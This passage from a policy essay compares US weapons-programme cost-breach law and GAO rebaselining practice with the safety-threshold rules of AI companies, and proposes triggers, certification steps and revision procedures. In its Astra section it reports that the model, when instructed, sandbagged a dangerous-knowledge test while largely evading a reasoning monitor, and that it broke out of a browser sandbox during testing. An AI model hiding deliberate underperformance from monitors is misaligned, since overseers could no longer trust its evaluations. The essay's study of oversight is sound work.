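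The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the trigger requires. A report and another round of tests take some staff time, while a delayed launch may lose the company months of revenue. The company can therefore use "cannot rule out" as the trigger for warnings and cheap safeguards, and the upper bound of the estimate for more expensive measures. The central estimate is a poor basis for either, because a result just below the threshold, like Anthropic's in August 2026, would require no action.

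Too many false alarms still do damage, because people learn to ignore or avoid them. Some analysts say programme managers can take steps to avoid reporting a Nunn-McCurdy breach. The company should therefore count its false alarms and use them to improve the test. Raising the threshold instead would also delay true alarms.

### Triggers for delay

A trigger that depends on a report cannot fire if nobody produces the report. According to GAO, the Department of Defense issued no comprehensive acquisition reports for fiscal year 2024, which officials attributed to the lack of a multi-year spending plan in that budget cycle. A trigger that measures growth also fails if there is no baseline. In fiscal year 2023, the military departments could not determine whether three of 21 weapon systems had critical growth in operating and support costs, because they had no earlier estimate.

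A safety framework therefore needs triggers for late tests and missing safeguards as well as for dangerous capabilities. Defence law has a precedent, since a delay of six months or more to a major milestone can require an extra quarterly report to Congress. AI companies release models too often to wait that long. The invented company could use these levels:

| What the company monitors | Warning | Breach |
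|---|---|---|
| Capability | Average score reaches 30% | Upper bound reaches 50% |
| Safeguard | Work falls 30 days behind schedule | A model that needs the safeguard is in use without it |
| Test | Seven days late | 30 days late, or the company releases the model untested |
| Decision | No decision 15 days after the testers report | No decision after 30 days, or by the planned release if that is sooner |

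The exact numbers matter less than setting them in advance. The company would record a test that ran three days late, as Anthropic's did, but the delay would not trigger a report.

The time limit for a decision should start when testers have reasonable cause to think a model has crossed the threshold, the same standard that applies to a programme manager. Testers should date their report so that nobody can restart the time limit by asking for another analysis. If the time limit expires without a decision, the company should treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Otherwise, it could keep the old rules in force by continuing to study the results, as a defence official can avoid the spending freeze by not making a determination.

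## Deciding what happens after a breach

If a trigger only requires a report, people can file the report and carry on. The original Nunn-McCurdy Act relied mainly on such reports. Congress later added investigations, signed certifications and a presumption that the programme will be cancelled. An AI company can choose from much the same measures.

| Consequence | What has to happen | Usual weakness |
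|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The people responsible say what went wrong | They can restate the breach instead of explaining it |
| Cause analysis | Investigators trace the breach to earlier decisions and events | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Certification | A named official signs that set conditions hold | Signing becomes routine |
| Suspension | Work stops until someone approves it again | Exceptions let much of it continue |
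| Stopping by default | Work ends unless someone certifies it by a deadline | Someone nearly always does |

A Nunn-McCurdy notice must cover 17 items, including the names of the people responsible for managing the programme and controlling its costs. But the Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that some programmes gave Congress technical reasons for a breach, while others reported only that costs had grown.

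### The steps after a critical breach

After a significant breach, the department owes Congress only the notice and an updated report. A critical breach requires much more. The Congressional Research Service set out the sequence in 2016, well before the reforms of December 2025:

1. The Secretary of Defense investigates the root cause of the cost growth.
2. The Secretary reassesses the programme with the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who leads the department's independent cost estimating. They estimate its cost with the current requirements, its cost with modified ones, the cost of reasonable alternatives and the amount other programmes would lose.
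3. The Secretary must end the programme unless he or she certifies it within 60 days of Congress receiving the updated report. The root-cause analysis goes to Congress with the certification.
4. If the programme survives, the department restructures it to deal with the root cause and withdraws its last milestone approval, the permission to enter its current phase. Until the programme wins a new approval, it needs special permission to sign contracts or take up options.
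5. The department tells Congress which other programmes lost money, and reviews the surviving programme regularly.

The Service lists four conditions that the Secretary must certify, in the exact words of the statute.

| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The programme is essential to national security | Little, because officials can say this of most major weapons |
| The Director finds the new cost estimates reasonable | A judgement from outside the programme's own management |
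| The programme matters more than those that will lose money to it | An open choice between programmes |
| Its managers can control further cost growth | A prediction that later reports can test |

The statute also requires an assurance that no cheaper alternative would meet the military need.

A programme that survives usually gets a new baseline, so certification also makes the next breach harder to reach.

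### How often programmes end

Few programmes are terminated after a breach. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compares four terminations with 37 programmes that have had breaches since 2007. The 37 comes from the Congressional Research Service, which was counting breaches rather than programmes. Thirteen of those were significant breaches, which carried no threat of termination. Of the 24 critical breaches, about one in six ended in termination.

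POGO calls the process a "box-checking exercise". The F-35 fighter programme continued after its critical breach, although its cost had nearly doubled. POGO also argues that Congress learns of breaches too late to intervene, and the Service's figures support this, since 20 of the 37 breaches came during production. By then the department has spent most of the development money and can save only what remains by cancelling, so a programme that was a mistake from the beginning may still look worth finishing.

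POGO wants to require the Secretary to get explicit approval from Congress to continue a programme after its first critical breach, or after a set number of them. Congress might approve just as routinely, because large programmes bring jobs to many members' districts, but its members would at least have to vote.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile. The project includes replacing more than 600 facilities across five states (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). The project had a critical breach in 2024, with cost growth that POGO puts at 81 per cent, and the department certified it to continue.

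As a result of the review, Sentinel did lose its Milestone B approval, which allows a programme to enter full development. In February 2026, officials expected a new decision by the end of the year and a rollout in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). On 5 December, an official said the new approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

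The breach led to a redesign but did not stop the Sentinel missile programme. By September 2026, engineers had stacked an inert missile upright, and the first flight tests were due in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The Air Force had also changed its plans for the launch sites and might buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

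The threat to terminate Sentinel was never very credible, because the Air Force would have had to keep an ageing missile in service longer, which carries its own risks. The certification also came long before a new baseline. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reports that new cost figures were still not ready as the decision approached. An AI company could avoid this gap by accepting a certification only if it includes the new target.

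### Whether the threat changes behaviour

Defenders of the act can reply that terminations are the wrong measure, since a threat that worked perfectly would produce no breaches and so no terminations. Representative David McCurdy, one of the act's sponsors, expected officials to fear the reaction of Congress, the public and the White House budget office, and therefore to ask whether a programme was still worth its new cost.

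The timing partly supports this argument. In 2009, Congress introduced the presumption of termination and the loss of milestone approval. Breaches averaged about six a year from 2007 to 2010 and just over two from 2011 to 2015. But budgets were also tight, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that more experienced staff, unusually stable leadership and better cost estimating, which the 2009 act also promoted, may have helped.

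The share of breaches that were critical is a rough test of whether managers were mainly trying to avoid the critical level. If they were, more overruns should have stopped at the significant level. The critical share fell from 15 of 25 breaches (60 per cent) between 2007 and 2010 to 12 of 24 (50 per cent) in the ten years from 2012, but a change that small could easily be chance. The figures are as consistent with tight budgets as with general caution about costs.

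### OpenAI's Astra determination

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about a dangerous model, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused work that fell short of its new security standard and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. That is milder than the framework's instruction to halt development until the company had specified those safeguards.

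By 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new secure systems first. It had also adopted a small version of stopping by default. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

More testing removed most of the doubt about Astra's abilities. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led exercise, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

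OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the alarm and two days after designating it Critical and judging its safeguards sufficient. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use the most advanced cyber functions.

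| | Critical Nunn-McCurdy breach | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for continuing | The Secretary of Defense | OpenAI, in a statement that names no official |
| Test | Conditions in a statute | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Cause analysis | Compulsory | Not required by the framework |
| Time from suspicion to certification | Up to 255 days | 25 days |
| Who receives the result | Congress, which controls the money | The public |

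The "sufficiently minimize" test is the weakest part of OpenAI's process. In a test of attempts to persuade models to help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards catch some of what the model lets through. But the framework sets no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5 per cent is enough.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evidence against the company's own conclusion. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly.

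The framework requires that if a High or Critical model turns out to be able to undermine its safeguards, the argument that those safeguards are adequate must hold despite that ability. OpenAI responds in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 in-house coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence may be enough to meet the requirement, but only OpenAI judged whether it was.

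A cause analysis would also have been useful, although crossing a capability threshold is not a failure in the way a cost overrun is. OpenAI had promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. Investigators could have asked when Astra first seemed likely to reach Critical, and why so much work fell short of the new security standard on the day OpenAI raised the alarm.

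### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A company can also soften the consequences of a breach by tying them to its competitors' behaviour. OpenAI's adjustment clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
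- publicly acknowledges the change;
- stays more protective than the other developer, and publishes information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90. OpenAI could lower its own to 91 and still be more protective than the rival, but nine requests would get through instead of one. Overall risk would stay about the same only if nearly all the people making those requests could have got equally good help from the rival. Applying the clause therefore requires judging whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, as well as how strong competitors' safeguards are.

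OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework applies none of the three conditions to that step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

Anthropic dropped its broader pause commitment in February 2026. It sets out its own rules in Appendix A of its current policy, where "highly capable" refers to a model that crosses the automated research threshold.

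| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
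| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's rules require it to do more when it is well ahead or its rivals are careful. Neither company has to pause in a close race against a careless competitor, when pausing would set it back the most.

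Anthropic's rules also depend on which situation the company is in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If several companies adopted the rule about careful competitors, each could wait for strong evidence about the others, and none would have to act first. Publishing detailed safety evidence would help, because it could trigger a rival's duty under the rule.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. OpenAI could add a similar rule to its adjustment clause.

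### Congress can stop paying

The comparison with weapons programmes is weakest on money. Congress pays for weapons and can stop funding them, whereas an AI company certifies its own model and then earns money from releasing it.

The Secretary of Defense also certifies the department's own programmes and doesn't need Congress to agree, so the contrast is smaller than it appears. But the Secretary has to defend the certification to people who vote on the next budget, and the money for an overrun has to come from other programmes. An AI company that releases a risky model faces no comparable constraint. Its investors and customers can withdraw their money, but most of them want the new model, and people who might be harmed by it have no say. Governments in some places can impose penalties, usually after the event.

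Self-certification can still slow a company down. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and nobody outside the company appears to have forced it to adopt them. But a company that judges itself is hard to compare with its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that in the same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Outsiders could not tell whether the two companies differed in their models, safeguards or standards, because they had no common judge.

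### Who else could certify

| Possible certifier | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board or a trust | Can see everything and may have the power to refuse | Has ties to the company and relies on its staff for information |
| An outside evaluator chosen by the company | Has technical skill and a reputation to protect | Needs the company's permission to look |
| A government testing institute | Doesn't depend on the company for income | May have little time and no power to block a release |
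| A regulator with licensing powers | Can refuse, and can treat all companies alike | Needs new law and scarce expertise, and may be slow |

Astra's release shows that outside testing can fall far short of certification. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time, could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it and when it is "available and feasible".

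Anthropic has stricter rules for the people who review its Risk Reports. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic can go ahead over their objections, although it writes that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

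Until a regulator can do that, a company could divide the job. Outside evaluators would certify the facts, such as what the model can do and whether its safeguards passed a test chosen before the breach. The board would then decide whether to continue, and a named director would sign the decision. If either refused, the model would stay suspended. The evaluators would need a fixed period of access and a fee that did not depend on their answer.

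The invented company could require its certification to state that:

- outside testers have measured the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards;
- no narrower release or short delay would bring most of the benefit at much lower risk;
- the company has published the cause of the breach and corrected it;
- the new target is ready, and the company will report it alongside the original.

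The company also has to define which activities must stop after a breach. It could suspend release, wider in-house use and further training for new abilities, since a ban on release alone would leave in-house use untouched. Safety testing could continue in secure conditions, much as OpenAI gave safety research priority in August, because a ban on all work would block the research needed to make the model safe. To keep certification from becoming routine, the company could borrow POGO's idea of a limit on repeated breaches. After a second breach by the same model, the board could lift the suspension only if the outside evaluators also recommended it.

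## Rules for changing a threshold openly

A company that has suspended work on a model can resume it by meeting the conditions for continuing or by rewriting the threshold that stopped the work. A framework therefore needs revision rules that let staff correct errors but not escape inconvenient results. By 2008, all 24 major US federal agencies had such rules for their computer projects, but GAO found every set incomplete.

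### What GAO found in 2008

The agencies were paying for 778 major computer projects that year. GAO surveyed the managers of a random sample of 180, and 99 per cent responded. It estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48 per cent of all major projects. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of roughly six or seven percentage points. Of the rebaselined projects, 51 per cent had been rebaselined at least twice and 11 per cent at least four times. The housing department had rebaselined one system seven times.

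GAO also asked why each project had last changed its baseline. Managers could give several reasons.

| Reason | Share of rebaselined projects |
|---|---|
| Change in requirements, objectives or scope | 55% |
| Change in funding | 44% |
| Inaccurate original baseline | 14% |
| Overruns caused by the project's performance | 4% |
| Overruns caused by the contractor's performance | 4% |
| Other | 41% |

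The agencies gave these explanations themselves, and they seldom blamed anyone's work. Some reasons were plainly sound. The Transportation Security Administration changed the baseline of its Secure Flight programme partly because Congress was worried about the privacy of personal data. But when GAO looked more closely, it found large overruns behind some of the new baselines. The cost of one aviation system had risen from $1 billion to $3.3 billion, and its completion date had slipped by more than nine years. The projected cost of Rescue 21, the Coast Guard radio system, had nearly tripled over four new baselines, and its completion date had moved from 2006 to 2011.

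GAO then compared each agency's rebaselining policy with five practices from its cost guide. The table shows how many of the 24 policies covered each practice.

| Practice | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the valid reasons for a new baseline | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Describe how to develop the new baseline | 0 | 13 | 11 |
| Specify who validates it, and how | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Name who decides, and by what criteria | 9 | 14 | 1 |
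| Document the decision, its reasons and the steps to prevent a recurrence | 6 | 15 | 3 |

No policy fully covered all five. The policy of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, didn't cover any of them, even in part. Agencies were better at requiring a manager's approval than at requiring anyone to check the new figures, so a manager could approve a baseline that nobody had checked.

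Agencies already needed approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to set new baselines for major projects. The office's guidance was to consider a new baseline only if the agency had reviewed the project, could probably meet the new goals and could show that the benefits still justified the cost. But the office had never specified what agencies' own policies should contain, and its staff told GAO they had no specific criteria for judging them. GAO recommended that the office set minimum elements for these policies. In June 2010, the office directed agencies in memorandum M-10-27 to adopt baseline management policies for their computer investments.

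### How nuclear construction projects get a new baseline

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, builds the plants that produce and maintain US nuclear weapons. Its procedure includes the independent check that most agencies lacked in 2008. GAO described the steps in September 2025:

1. The contractor proposes a new cost, a new schedule or both.
2. NNSA officials review the proposal and conduct an independent project review and an independent cost estimate or cost review. For larger projects, an office elsewhere in the department makes the estimate.
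3. Project officials reconcile the figures and propose a new baseline.
4. Senior managers at NNSA or the department approve it, depending on the project's revised cost.

The department also requires an independent analysis of the root causes and a plan to correct them. The second step matters most because someone other than the contractor produces an estimate. A reviewer who only checks the contractor's estimate is likely to stay close to it.

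This procedure did not make NNSA open about its overruns. The law requires the agency to tell Congress within 30 days of determining that a defence construction project with a baseline above $65 million will exceed that baseline by more than 25 per cent. Seven of 14 projects had overrun by that much or were likely to. NNSA had sent notices for only two, about three and five months after setting their new baselines.

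Officials told GAO that they had held back notices until the new baselines were ready, which can take more than a year. At the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee, department documents from November 2022 indicated that two of three subprojects would exceed their baselines by more than 25 per cent, and the third by nearly as much. The department approved new baselines for two of the three in December 2024, one of them 91 per cent above the original. By June 2025, Congress had not received the formal notice for either. NNSA officials said they had shared cost information through monthly reports and informal emails, but these lack the certification and root-cause analysis that the law requires.

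A legitimate reason for a revision can also become an excuse for not reporting it. The cost of an upgrade to the W88 nuclear warhead rose from about $1.45 billion in its first report to $2.83 billion, or 95 per cent. NNSA attributes the overrun to a change in scope and now measures growth from a baseline it set in 2016, which makes the increase about 8 per cent. It does not treat a change in a weapon's scope as something it must report to Congress, although an official in its own cost-estimating office suggested to GAO that the law requires it to.

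### Turning the practices into rules

An AI company can adapt these practices for any revision that loosens a threshold, its operational test or the safeguards attached to it.

The framework should list the permitted reasons for changing a threshold. Qualifying reasons would include new evidence that a test misjudges danger, a change in the threat, and ambiguous wording. An approaching launch or a late safeguard would not qualify. Anthropic gave a qualifying reason in 2024, when it stopped treating a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further tests instead. It had concluded that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections.

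Managers who choose a reason from a list will tend to pick the most respectable one, so the company should attach evidence for its choice. It should be particularly careful with one of GAO's examples, which allows an agency to rebaseline when the gap between plan and performance has grown too large to be meaningful. A capability test that every new model passes by a wide margin fits that description, but the models may really be dangerous, so the company would need separate evidence that they are not.

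Independent validation can follow the nuclear procedure. An outside evaluator derives its own threshold from the same threat model and test data as the company, before seeing the company's proposal. Suppose the invented company wants to raise its threshold from 50 to 80 per cent of the laboratory tasks, and the evaluator arrives at 60 per cent. The two then explain the difference in writing. If they cannot resolve it, the company may raise its threshold only to 60 per cent.

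A named director with no responsibility for products or revenue should approve the change. NNSA sends its costlier revisions to more senior managers. A company could similarly let its head of safety approve wording changes that alter no result, and send changes that loosen a threshold to the board.

#### Notice and public comment

The company should publish the proposed text, a redline and its evidence at least 30 days before a loosening can take effect, and invite comments. It would have to answer the substantial comments before the director signs, but would not have to accept them. One purpose of publishing a framework is to let outsiders criticise it before the company uses it to make decisions, and they cannot do that if the text changes days before a launch. Anthropic released Opus 4 eight days after version 2.2 of its policy softened the insider standard. With 30 days' notice, the softer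 standard could not have applied to that release.

A reasonable objection to this is that companies learn most about a threshold as a model approaches it, so an honest one may conclude at the last minute that a lower standard is safe. Another is that the framework is voluntary, so its critics have no obvious right to make the company wait. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, makes the related point that the company could always revise its policy, although many readers thought it had bound itself.

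But outsiders cannot distinguish an honest late judgement from a convenient one, and a notice period leaves the company free to make either, as long as it does so in public and somewhat earlier. The practical objections are more serious. Some evidence, such as questions about pathogens, is too dangerous to publish, so the company would have to show it to vetted reviewers instead. A proposal to change a threshold may also reveal to rivals what an unreleased model can do.

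#### Models already under assessment

Large AI companies nearly always have some model under assessment, so a ban on loosening thresholds during any assessment could prevent them from ever doing so. The ban should therefore apply model by model. The framework version in force when testers first assess a model governs that model until the company has decided what to do with it. Later versions of the same model, including renamed ones, stay under the same rules.

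Testers may still discover during an assessment that their test is faulty. The company can then seek an exception for that model, with the same certification it would need after a breach. This leaves the threshold unchanged for every other model and makes the company defend a particular decision instead of presenting it as a general improvement to the policy.

#### Running both thresholds

After the notice period, the company should apply the old and new thresholds side by side for one full round of tests. During that round, it still follows the old threshold but publishes the results for both. If the new threshold never triggers anything, readers can see that before it takes effect. For the invented company, which tests every three months, notice and overlap together would take about four months. The rule's main drawback is that if the old threshold really was too strict, the company would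 keep unnecessary safeguards for those four months.

Each proposal should also list the decisions it would alter. The company would give the result under the old and new versions for every model in use, every release in the past year and every pending decision. The list might show that, under the new version, two past releases would not have needed outside testing and a model due next month would not need it. That model would still get outside testing, because its assessment began under the old rules.

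### What the companies' procedures require now

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published procedures for changing their frameworks. OpenAI has separate procedures for its Preparedness Framework and for the legal companion it published in May 2026.

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes or reviews changes | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose them | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them | Any of several senior officials, the advisory group or executive leaders may propose them |
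| Who decides | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | The legal team oversees the process; two boards or their committees review material updates |
| Outside validation | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| When the public learns | By the day the change takes effect | No deadline | Within 30 days after a material update |
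| Public comment | None | None | None |

Anthropic has the strongest rule on approval, because its board decides whether to make a change. But the Trust is only consulted, and the two officials who propose changes also make the final judgement on most Risk Reports. The company may publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Its explanations can also lack detail. When it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, the only explanation it gave in the changelog was that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern".

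Anthropic's rule also covers only the policy's text. Under its first policy, the board approved evaluations in advance. Anthropic ended that in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. That is a good reason to let staff improve individual questions and prompts freely, but the board should approve any increase in a pass mark, because raising it can have the same effect as rewriting the threshold.

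At OpenAI, the official who decides whether to release a model also decides whether to change the framework. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, directly or through a delegate, and can act without its advice. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, so a review would have been due by April 2026. However, it could complete a review without changing or publishing anything.

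OpenAI has better disclosure rules for the Frontier Governance Framework than for the Preparedness Framework, since it must publish a justification for each material update, though readers may not see it until a month after the change. But OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the weaker rules cover the more important document.

### When a threshold must change at once

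Four months is far too long to wait if a company discovers that a threshold is dangerously loose. OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 shows how quickly a company may need to act. After OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability on 7 August, it extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Eleven days later, it announced its framework rewrite and said it intended to involve outside organisations. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs.

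The stricter measures therefore came at least seven weeks before the text. That was the right order, since waiting for an agreed document would have left Astra under weaker controls. OpenAI also kept to the existing definition during the assessment, and designated Astra as Critical under that definition on 1 September. But a company can drop an unwritten measure as easily as it introduced it. It would be better to add the measure to the framework immediately as a short, dated amendment and leave the full rewrite for later.

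Tightening and loosening a threshold need separate rules because mistakes in each have different consequences. A company that wrongly tightens a threshold loses time and money but can usually reverse the decision, whereas wrongly loosening one may contribute to a catastrophe.

| | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Immediately | After 30 days' notice and one round of overlap |
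| Who can approve it | The head of safety or any director | The board, after outside validation |
| Models under assessment | Covered | Not covered |
| Public comment | Afterwards | Before the decision |
| Published reasons | Within seven days | With the proposal |

OpenAI's framework already has a fast track that lets the Safety Advisory Group handle a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. Anthropic's has no separate fast track, but its board can approve and publish a change on the same day. The weakness of having a single rule is that the board can loosen a threshold as quickly as it can tighten one.

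Staff would hesitate to tighten a threshold in an emergency if undoing a mistake took four months. The company should therefore treat an emergency measure as provisional for its first 90 days. In that period it can withdraw the measure without notice or overlap if an outside evaluator agrees in writing that the alarm was false. Withdrawal restores the earlier text, and any looser threshold still has to go through the slow procedure. If nobody withdraws the measure within 90 days, it becomes permanent, so inaction doesn't loosen the threshold.

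NNSA officials told GAO that some laws could discourage prompt reporting of cost growth, because they may reduce officials' bonuses and contractors' awards after a notice is issued. For the same reason, an AI company should not penalise a person who reports that a threshold is too loose, even if the report delays a launch on which colleagues' bonuses depend.

### When the direction is in dispute

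Separate rules for loosening a threshold give a company a reason to call every revision a tightening or a clarification. Many revisions also tighten a threshold for some models and loosen it for others. The simplest solution is to treat any rewrite as two changes, the addition of a new threshold and the removal of an old one. The company may add the new threshold at once, because doing so can only bring more models under the safeguards, but it has to wait to remove the old one, because that can only release models from them.

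Until the old threshold lapses, a model needs the safeguards if it crosses either version. A revision that only brings more models under the safeguards therefore takes effect immediately, while one that only exempts models takes effect when the old threshold lapses. If a revision does both, the stricter parts apply immediately and the looser parts wait, so nobody has to agree first on whether it is stricter or looser overall.

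Anthropic's revision tightened its weapons threshold in one respect and loosened it in another. The threshold now covers less destructive weapons, but a model must be able to replace a leading specialist to cross it. Under this rule, the broader coverage would have started when the revision took effect on 26 May 2026. A model that could significantly help a team build a far more destructive weapon, but couldn't replace a specialist, would have stayed over the threshold until the notice and overlap periods ended.

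The July 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's automated research threshold would have counted as a pure loosening, since any acceleration that meets the new definition also meets the April one. If Anthropic had proposed it on 8 July, the notice period would have ended on 7 August. The Risk Report of 14 August would then have fallen in the overlap, so Anthropic would have had to publish a result under each definition, with the April one still in force.

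The method is harder to apply when a revision replaces one safeguard with another, such as human reviewers with automated monitors. If the company can run both during the overlap, it should. If the two conflict, it should keep the old safeguard until the outside evaluator finds that the new one is at least as effective against the same attacks. If the evaluator cannot tell, the company should treat the replacement as a loosening.

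## Publishing the record and having it checked

Notice periods and signed approvals restrain a company only if outsiders can see whether it kept to them. Congress has decades of experience with one part of that problem, making officials report the same facts on a fixed schedule.

### Reports on a timetable

The Defense Department's Selected Acquisition Reports set out each major programme's cost, schedule and performance. According to a Congressional Research Service description from June 2025, before the December reforms, the department had to send Congress a report every year, within 30 days of the President's budget. It had to send an extra one within 45 days of the end of any quarter in which it found that a programme's cost had risen by 15 per cent or more, or that a major milestone had been delayed by six months or more. If it revised a baseline, it had to include the revision in the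 programme's next report.

The yearly report was due even when nothing had gone wrong. If a company publishes only when it has something to announce, readers cannot tell whether its silence means good or bad results. But AI companies should not tie their reports to the budget, as the yearly report was, because a gap in budget planning can stop the reports, as it did for fiscal year 2024. They should also publish a revision at once instead of saving it for the next report.

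A yearly cycle is too slow for AI in any case. Anthropic had three definitions of its automated research threshold in under five months, so an annual report could have missed one entirely. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, come closer to the right pace. The invented company tests its models every three months and could publish:

- every model's result under the original and current thresholds, within 14 days of each round of tests;
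- a notice of any warning or breach level it has reached, within seven days;
- a full account of its thresholds, safeguards, late tests and false alarms, once a year.

### Results that a revision makes unreliable

Figures published on time can still mislead if the target they are measured against is about to change. In June 2009, the White House's Office of Management and Budget launched the IT Dashboard, a public website with ratings for about 800 federal computer projects. Agencies updated their figures every month, and a formula turned the gap between planned and actual cost into a score out of ten.

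GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2011) checked the ratings of eight projects. The General Services Administration was rebaselining one of them, which made that project's figures unreliable, and officials had not disclosed this on the dashboard. GAO recommended that the agency disclose when a project is being rebaselined, and the agency agreed.

An AI company is in a similar position when it keeps publishing results from a test that its staff have decided is faulty. From the day someone formally proposes a revision, the company should label every affected result "revision pending" and give the date of the proposal.

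GAO also found that the ratings combined recent work with all earlier work. An Interior Department project kept a normal cost rating from December 2010 to March 2011, although its recent costs needed attention. A company that reported an average across a year's models could hide a dangerous new model in the same way.

The ratings became more accurate as GAO kept checking. In a March 2011 review, GAO found errors in six of ten cost ratings and nine of ten schedule ratings. In a November review, it found errors in four of eight cost ratings and one of eight schedule ratings. The two reviews covered different agencies, and GAO credited the improvement to a better formula, so this is weak evidence that auditing made officials more careful. Every error GAO found in November made a project look worse than it was, so an outside check can also clear people.

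### The change record, field by field

Regular reports cover current results, but readers also need the history of each threshold. The entry below is for the invented company, which wanted to raise its threshold from 50 to 80 per cent of the laboratory tasks but had to accept its evaluator's figure of 60.

| Field | What the company records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number and version | A number it never reuses | Change 7, version 2.3 to 2.4 |
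| Dates | Proposal, approval and start | 1 March, 7 April, 1 July |
| Part affected | Threshold, test, safeguard, coverage, date or reporting | Operational test |
| Text | Exact old and new wording, with a redline | "Half of the tasks" becomes "60 per cent of the tasks" |
| Direction | Tighter, looser or both | Looser |
| Distance from the original | The first version and the total change | Originally 50%; now 10 points higher |
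| Reason and evidence | A permitted reason and the data behind it | The test overstated danger: 40 volunteers scored 50–59%, and none could complete a full trial with a harmless stand-in |
| Outside view | The evaluator's own threshold | 60%, against the company's proposed 80% |
| People | Who proposed, approved and opposed it | Proposed by the head of testing; approved by the board, four votes to one; dissent attached |
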